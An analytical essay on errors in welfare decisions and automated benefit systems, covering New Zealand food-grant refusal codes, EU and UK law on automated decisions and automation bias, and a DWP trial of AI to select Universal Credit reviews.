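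A student in Christchurch received the same explanation for a refusal in January 2026. The Spinoff's *Ministry apologises after beneficiary told food ‘not an essential need’* (2026) reports that staff had told her she had reached her monthly allowance of $100. The ministry apologised for the letter and said it was reminding staff to choose the correct reason. Both applicants later received a grant.

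The ministry told 1News that the thousands of other cases were also administrative errors, and that a wrong code did not mean the refusal was wrong. This is plausible, since in both individual cases staff had given the applicant a different reason, and nobody seems to have believed that food was inessential. But staff could still choose the code for a food grant years after the ministry learned of the problem. Removing that option for food grants would probably have worked better than reminding people not to choose it.

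Automation bias does not explain these letters, because a person made the decision and the software only reported it. The code was blunt rather than euphemistic, so it made an ordinary refusal look outrageous, while milder reasons attracted much less attention. In 2025, for example, staff refused more than 18,000 applications because the circumstances "could have been reasonably foreseen". Trudy Burrows, who runs a food pantry in Christchurch, pointed out that people who live from one benefit payment to the next cannot save for a puncture.

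Correcting the code would not change that judgment. The Child Poverty Action Group made a similar complaint in Waatea News' *FOOD IS ESSENTIAL*, saying that the ministry's explanation did not address why families in emergency hardship were going without help.

Staff refused 3.96 percent of food-grant applications in 2023 and 6.33 percent in 2025, according to McGregor, a journalist at The Spinoff, who reported that the Ministry of Social Development attributed the rise to "strengthened hardship approvals". According to the ministry's *Official Information Act Request* (2024), from December 2023 staff needed additional approval for single payments above $400, held more meetings with applicants and sometimes required them to use budgeting services. The ministry acknowledged that these changes had probably increased refusals.

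At the 2023 refusal rate, staff would have refused about 33,000 fewer of the 1.4 million applications in 2025. That difference is four times the number of wrong codes in six years. The policy may not account for all of it, because the applicants may also have changed. The ministry describes the policy as a return to its practices before the pandemic, and says the grants are for unexpected needs rather than regular support. People can disagree with that position, but the phrase "strengthened hardship approvals" makes it harder to see that the disagreement is about giving fewer people money for food.

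### Error rates and exclusion errors

The ministry defended itself with a percentage. Staff had used the wrong code, it said, for 0.094 percent of more than 8.5 million applications. The arithmetic is right, but most of those applications succeeded, so the code could not have appeared on them. A more informative figure is

share of refusals with the wrong code = share of applications with the wrong code / refusal rate.

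The ministry says it approves 94 to 96 percent of food-grant applications each year. If the 8.5 million were all food-grant applications, and staff refused about 5 percent of them, the wrong code appeared on about 1.9 percent of refusals. That is twenty times the ministry's figure. It is still small, but neither percentage measures how many people should have received a grant.

| What someone might want to know | Answer |
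|---|---|
| How many applications had the wrong code? | 0.094% |
| How many refusals had the wrong code? | about 2% |
| How many food-grant applications did staff refuse in 2025? | 6.33% |
| How many refused applicants qualified for a grant? | Unknown |
| How many people left before staff recorded a request? | Unknown |

The final question was about one office, in the Wellington suburb of Newtown. The Ministry of Social Development replied that staff would have to search individual files to answer it (*Official Information Act Request*, 2026). Anyone who gives up in the queue is therefore missing from both the refusal rate and any error rate based on recorded decisions.

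An error rate can hide the number of people affected, as in the earlier example of 100,000 claimants, and it can also combine very different losses. An agency that makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions has an error rate of 1 percent, whether it overpaid 1,000 people by $5 or left them all without food. To compare the harm, an agency would have to consider

total loss = sum of (people affected × loss to each person),

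and it would need to include losses such as hunger that it can't easily express in dollars.

Economists who study welfare programmes have more precise terms. An exclusion error is a failure to pay someone who qualifies, and an inclusion error is a payment to someone who doesn't. The exclusion error rate is

eligible people who receive nothing / all eligible people.

This measure can help claimants. Lawyers in the South African case used an estimate of wrongful exclusions, and a number is more useful to a court than a general complaint that the system is cruel.

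The word "error" suggests an accident. *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026) reports Judge Twala's view that the design of the South African grant system served to keep people out. The government denies this. If Twala is right, better data would not be enough to stop those exclusions.

The term "procedural denial" is similarly ambiguous. It usually means that an agency refused someone over an unfinished step, such as a missed interview or a missing document. The term describes what is missing from the file, and an agency can use it without finding out whether the household was entitled to food aid. But critics use the term too. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* uses it in arguing that complicated procedures create serious barriers to American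 food aid.

Technical terms can help reveal harm if they come with the number of people affected and what those people lost. Hickey (2026), in *When the Welfare System Gets It Wrong, an Apology Is Not Enough*, asks readers to consider the New Zealand refusals from the point of view of a hungry person who has asked the state for help. The ministry could keep its vocabulary and still do this by checking a random sample of refusals and asking the applicants how long they went without enough to eat.

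## Does requiring a human to decide prevent the harm?

Lawmakers usually respond to automated decisions by requiring a person to take part in them. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The rule isn't limited to AI, so it would also cover a computer that divided someone's income by 26 and demanded repayment.

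There are three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if it needs the decision for a contract or if the person has explicitly agreed to it, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. The third matters most to governments. It lets a state authorise automated decisions by law if the law also protects the people affected.

The word "solely" lets an agency avoid the rule by having a caseworker click "approve" and saying that a person decided. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines from 2018, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it is still unclear how much human involvement is enough, and that outsiders can hardly ever prove that a human really made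 the decision.

### When a score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan, and she asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her a general outline but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing.

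Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied this test when it sent the case about the employment service's scoring system back to the lower court. The test depends on what officials do, not on their formal powers, so an agency can't easily avoid it by adding a token reviewer. But applying it is difficult, because a high acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether officials defer to a score or agree with it.

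### Awareness as a legal duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further by naming automation bias. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits.

| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Provider (whoever develops the system) | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Enable them to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. |
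| Deployer (the agency that uses it) | Under Article 26, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. |

An agency that builds its own system has both sets of duties. None of them applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt or the Polish points formula.

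Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They see three problems with how it does so.

First, the duty falls on the provider alone, when it should at least be shared with the deployer. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and supervision, which also affect automation bias. Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could still read the two articles together and require deployers to address the causes they control.

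Second, the Act asks for awareness of the bias rather than a reduction in it. A provider might add a paragraph to the manual and consider that enough. A lighter caseload could reduce over-reliance without raising awareness of it, but it isn't clear that the Act requires one. Laux and Ruschemeier think it should, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on what works.

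The third problem is proving that an official was biased. One bad decision isn't enough evidence, and re-creating the working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine reviewers' training or time stamps showing how long they spent on each file. A court may also have no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. In one of their examples, a provider treats hiring as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's. An employer then interviews four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. This gives the reviewer a warning sign but not a finding of discrimination, and with numbers this small, interviewing one more woman would have closed the gap.

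They also warn of a loophole that lets a provider decide for itself that a listed system isn't high-risk, for example because it only supports an assessment a human has already completed. Automation bias could still make such a system decisive. The loophole is smaller for benefit offices, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals, as most fraud scores do.

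### Britain and the United States

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 22 prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. Since February 2026, organisations may make such decisions if they tell the person, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means.

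An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its impact before using it. The term covers AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must also train the staff who use it, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a human review and a chance to appeal. Senior officials can waive these requirements. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and much of the rest of the welfare system, so it would not have covered Michigan's fraud software or Arkansas's care algorithm.

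The American rules are weaker in that a person can't enforce a memorandum in court as they could a statute. But they require testing before use, whereas the limits in Article 22 don't apply even to an untested system if a human has a real part in each decision. British law works the same way. An agency that promises a human decision therefore removes some of the claimant's rights, including the right to be told that the decision was automated. Other laws on data protection and discrimination still apply.

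### Legitimacy and blame

Ben Green, a public policy scholar, objects to relying on human oversight as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people will catch a system's errors. Research suggests that people are bad at this. The promise of oversight then makes a flawed system seem acceptable, so a government can adopt a tool it could not have defended on its own merits. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

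Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency put it into use.

His first premise is too sweeping, because staff in Allegheny County noticed many wrong scores. But it took a study of that office to find this out, which supports his remedy. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems governments would have rejected if they couldn't promise human review. Governments do use the promise as a defence. When a journalist asked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) about the small savings from one of its fraud models, a spokesperson replied that "real people always make the final call".

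The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for the last step in Green's argument is "moral crumple zone". The nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a 2019 article, Elish discussed the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. Early accounts of both focused on operators' mistakes, although confusing instruments and automation had made those mistakes much more likely.

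British subpostmasters are an even clearer example, because the Post Office prosecuted them for shortfalls that its own software could create. New Zealand's welfare ministry blamed staff for choosing a refusal code that its own menu still offered. But senior officials are sometimes blamed too. After Robodebt, the official findings of corruption concerned two senior public servants, though those findings took a royal commission and almost seven years.

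*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes a similar problem between organisations. The committee of MPs and peers found that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to those who use their systems. It wants responsibility to lie with whoever can best prevent the harm.

### What defenders of human review reply

Regulators have mostly responded to bad oversight by calling for better oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier cite an opinion on the draft AI Act in which the EU's data protection bodies said that qualified human oversight could help protect people's rights under Article 22. This is reasonable, but it leaves open what an agency should do if it can't afford qualified reviewers. Laux and Ruschemeier add that an agency could meet every requirement of Article 14 and still make an automated decision under SCHUFA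 if the score in practice decides the case.

A better defence of requiring a human decision is that a person can do more than catch errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that the human may also be there to give reasons, respect the dignity of the person affected, slow the process down or take responsibility. They criticise lawmakers for seldom saying which of these they want. A refused claimant may value talking to somebody who can listen, even if the refusal is correct. Someone also has to deal with facts that no database records, such as the sister's deposit that counted as income in South Africa.

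These arguments justify having a person somewhere in the process. They give weaker support for a reviewer who sees a score, has two minutes and never meets the claimant, because that reviewer cannot listen to the claimant or explain the decision to them.

### What reduces over-reliance

Making people decide before they see the advice is a promising measure. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this online in 2021 with 199 people, who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in pictured meals. Some had to answer first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. They did not eliminate it, and participants liked the most effective designs least.

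Forming a view before seeing an AI's advice can also make people stubborn. In a 2022 experiment, Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The two American child-welfare offices already have staff form a view before they see the score, but neither compared this with showing the score first.

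Whether accountability reduces errors depends on what people are held accountable for. Students made fewer errors when Skitka and colleagues held them responsible for accuracy, but telling people they were responsible for a hiring decision did not make them check more. Requiring people to give reasons only when they override the system may even make matters worse, because they can avoid explaining themselves by agreeing with it.

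Warnings, the measure closest to the AI Act's wording, have done little on their own. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors by about a third but left omission errors unchanged. The hiring and lending professionals in the European Commission's study followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one despite a warning. People seem to learn more from experience. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial plant with an automated adviser. They told one group that the adviser could fail and let the other group see it fail during training. The second group checked the adviser's recommendations more thoroughly afterwards, though not completely.

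Explaining an AI's answers has had mixed results. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, mostly using maze puzzles. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. A useful explanation for a caseworker might therefore point to the payslip that conflicts with the claim, since a list of the factors that raised the score gives the caseworker nothing to check. Dutch police officers were the only officials in any of these experiments, and explanations had no significant effect on their trust.

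Giving reviewers more time also helps. In a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, people who predicted students' performance stuck less closely to an AI's wrong suggestions when they had longer to think. The extra time may require less staffing than agencies assume. In the earlier example of an agency with 5,750 flagged claimants, raising the time per file from 2 minutes to 20 would take about 1,725 more hours a year, roughly the work of one employee.

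Agencies could also plant errors in the queue, which makes errors less rare and keeps people looking for them. Airports do something similar with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. People miss targets more often when they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7 percent of targets that appeared in half of the images, and 30 percent of targets that appeared in one image in a hundred.

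Agencies can also use fictional cases to measure how well the review works. Suppose the same agency adds 100 fictional claimants with false flags, and reviewers clear 60 of them. The true clearance rate is then probably between 50 and 70 percent, so of the 4,950 real people wrongly flagged, roughly 1,500 to 2,450 would stay flagged. Few agencies could make even this rough an estimate today. The fictional cases would have to resemble real ones closely, because if reviewers could recognise them, the results would look too good.

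Studies have tested all these measures mainly on students, online volunteers or professionals outside government, usually for about an hour. Nobody knows whether a caseworker would still benefit from them after a year.

### A live test in Britain

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the DWP was testing an AI model to choose which claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, its staff should review. The department said that staff would make all the decisions.

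These "targeted case reviews" check whether a claimant is receiving the right amount. A review can find error or fraud by the claimant, but it can also find that the department has paid too little (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*). In December 2024 a minister, Andrew Western, told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to select cases for review (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). The live test is therefore a change of policy.

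On 9 October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. In the reply, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister said the department doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures on referrals. That statement can be consistent with the live test because a review isn't formally a fraud investigation, but the two may feel the same to a claimant who has to produce months of bank statements.

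Since 2021, an older DWP model has scored requests for advances, the loans that tide people over until their first Universal Credit payment. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that over three years staff rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests referred by the model, which saved less than £5 million. The department would not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model, and it attributes most of the fall in advances fraud to other controls.

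The department's analysis found that the model was more likely to refer foreign nationals than British ones. Staff then rejected the referred requests of both groups at the same rate. Whether this means the extra referrals were justified depends on how often staff reject incorrectly referred requests. The earlier formula for accepted ratings applies here. If a share *t* of referrals is correct, and reviewers reject all of those and a share *d* of the rest, they reject *t* + (1 − *t*)*d* of all referrals.

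Suppose referrals are correct for 30 percent of one group and only 20 percent of another.

| How often reviewers accept a wrong flag | First group rejected | Second group rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 20% |
| Half the time | 65% | 60% |
| Nine times in ten | 93% | 92% |

The two groups look more equal when reviewers defer to the model more, so automation bias could keep the test from detecting discrimination. There is some evidence that these reviewers used their own judgment. The model was also more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, and staff were less likely to reject those referrals, a difference that pure deference would not produce. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it. The department could not test for bias by race or sex because it lacked the data.

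Having a human make the final decision also does not reduce the burden of being selected for review. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim the department reviewed repeatedly from August 2024, although her doctor had warned that she was a suicide risk. The department is supposed to leave six months between reviews, but twice it started a new one sooner. The complaints examiner upheld two of her complaints, and in late November 2026 the department told her that it would not review her again. Nothing suggests that the model selected her. People ran these reviews and ignored her requests to speak to the welfare team, so improving the model would not have been enough to prevent the harm. However, a worse model could put many more people through the same process.

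She could not have used her right to human review against this. According to a February 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department tells people when it may have made an automated decision about them and how to ask for a human review. If a model chooses the claims and staff then make every decision, there may be no automated decision to tell anyone about.

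### Remedies that don't depend on the reviewer

Testing a system against the law before anyone uses it can catch mistakes that no reviewer could correct later. Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, examined 71 American court dockets and found that systems departed from the law because of errors in turning legal requirements into code. Lawyers could write test cases with known answers for the programmers to run. One such test, about a student who worked for half the year, would have exposed the error in income averaging. Court cases are a good source of these tests because they over-represent failures serious enough to attract a lawyer, but for the same reason they are a poor guide to how common such failures are.

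A test on live cases can find problems that a test on old data would miss, as Amsterdam discovered when its welfare model produced more investigations instead of fewer. But a live test puts real people at risk, so an agency should decide in advance what result would make it stop the test.

Publishing formulas and thresholds lets outsiders find the policy choice, unless the useful parts are left out. Britain requires government departments to describe their algorithms in a public register, which had 125 entries by April 2026. The entry for the advances model redacts 17 fields, on the grounds that the details could help fraudsters. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework", because people can appeal against redactions under freedom of information law but not in the register. The risk of fraud may justify hiding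 which answers raise a score, but it doesn't justify hiding how many people the model refers or how many of them turn out to be honest.

The people affected by a decision have the strongest motive to find errors in it, and giving them reasons helps them do so. In a 2025 case about an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after a credit check, the Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. The explanation could include how a change in the data would have changed the result, which would tell a claimant what to dispute. The AI Act will add a right to an explanation of decisions based on many high-risk systems.

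Agencies can also limit the damage while a dispute continues. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must hold a hearing before it stops welfare payments to someone who depends on them. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed the person's loss, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards against the cost to the government.

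The same calculation can be done for fraud flags. If the agency with 5,750 flagged claimants suspended a £400 monthly payment to each, it would withhold £320,000 from people committing fraud and £1.98 million from people who were not. Britain's DWP used to suspend Universal Credit payments automatically when its model flagged a claim, according to Big Issue. In January 2024 a senior official, Neil Couling, told MPs that it had stopped. BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* quotes him as saying the change followed "feedback from claimants and elected representatives". The change protected every honest claimant the model flagged from an automatic suspension, regardless of how carefully the reviewer read the file.

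The last option is to abolish the system. Poland ended its profiling of the unemployed, and Amsterdam dropped its model after the pilot. This is the surest way to stop a system's errors, but something has to replace it. Before the DWP moved applications for advances online, applicants had to attend a meeting in person, which is hard for people who are ill or live far from an office. A randomised trial found that using scores in child protection reduced injuries to children, so some children might be injured if agencies stopped using them. Abolishing the Dutch risk model would have left the all-or-nothing repayment rule in place.
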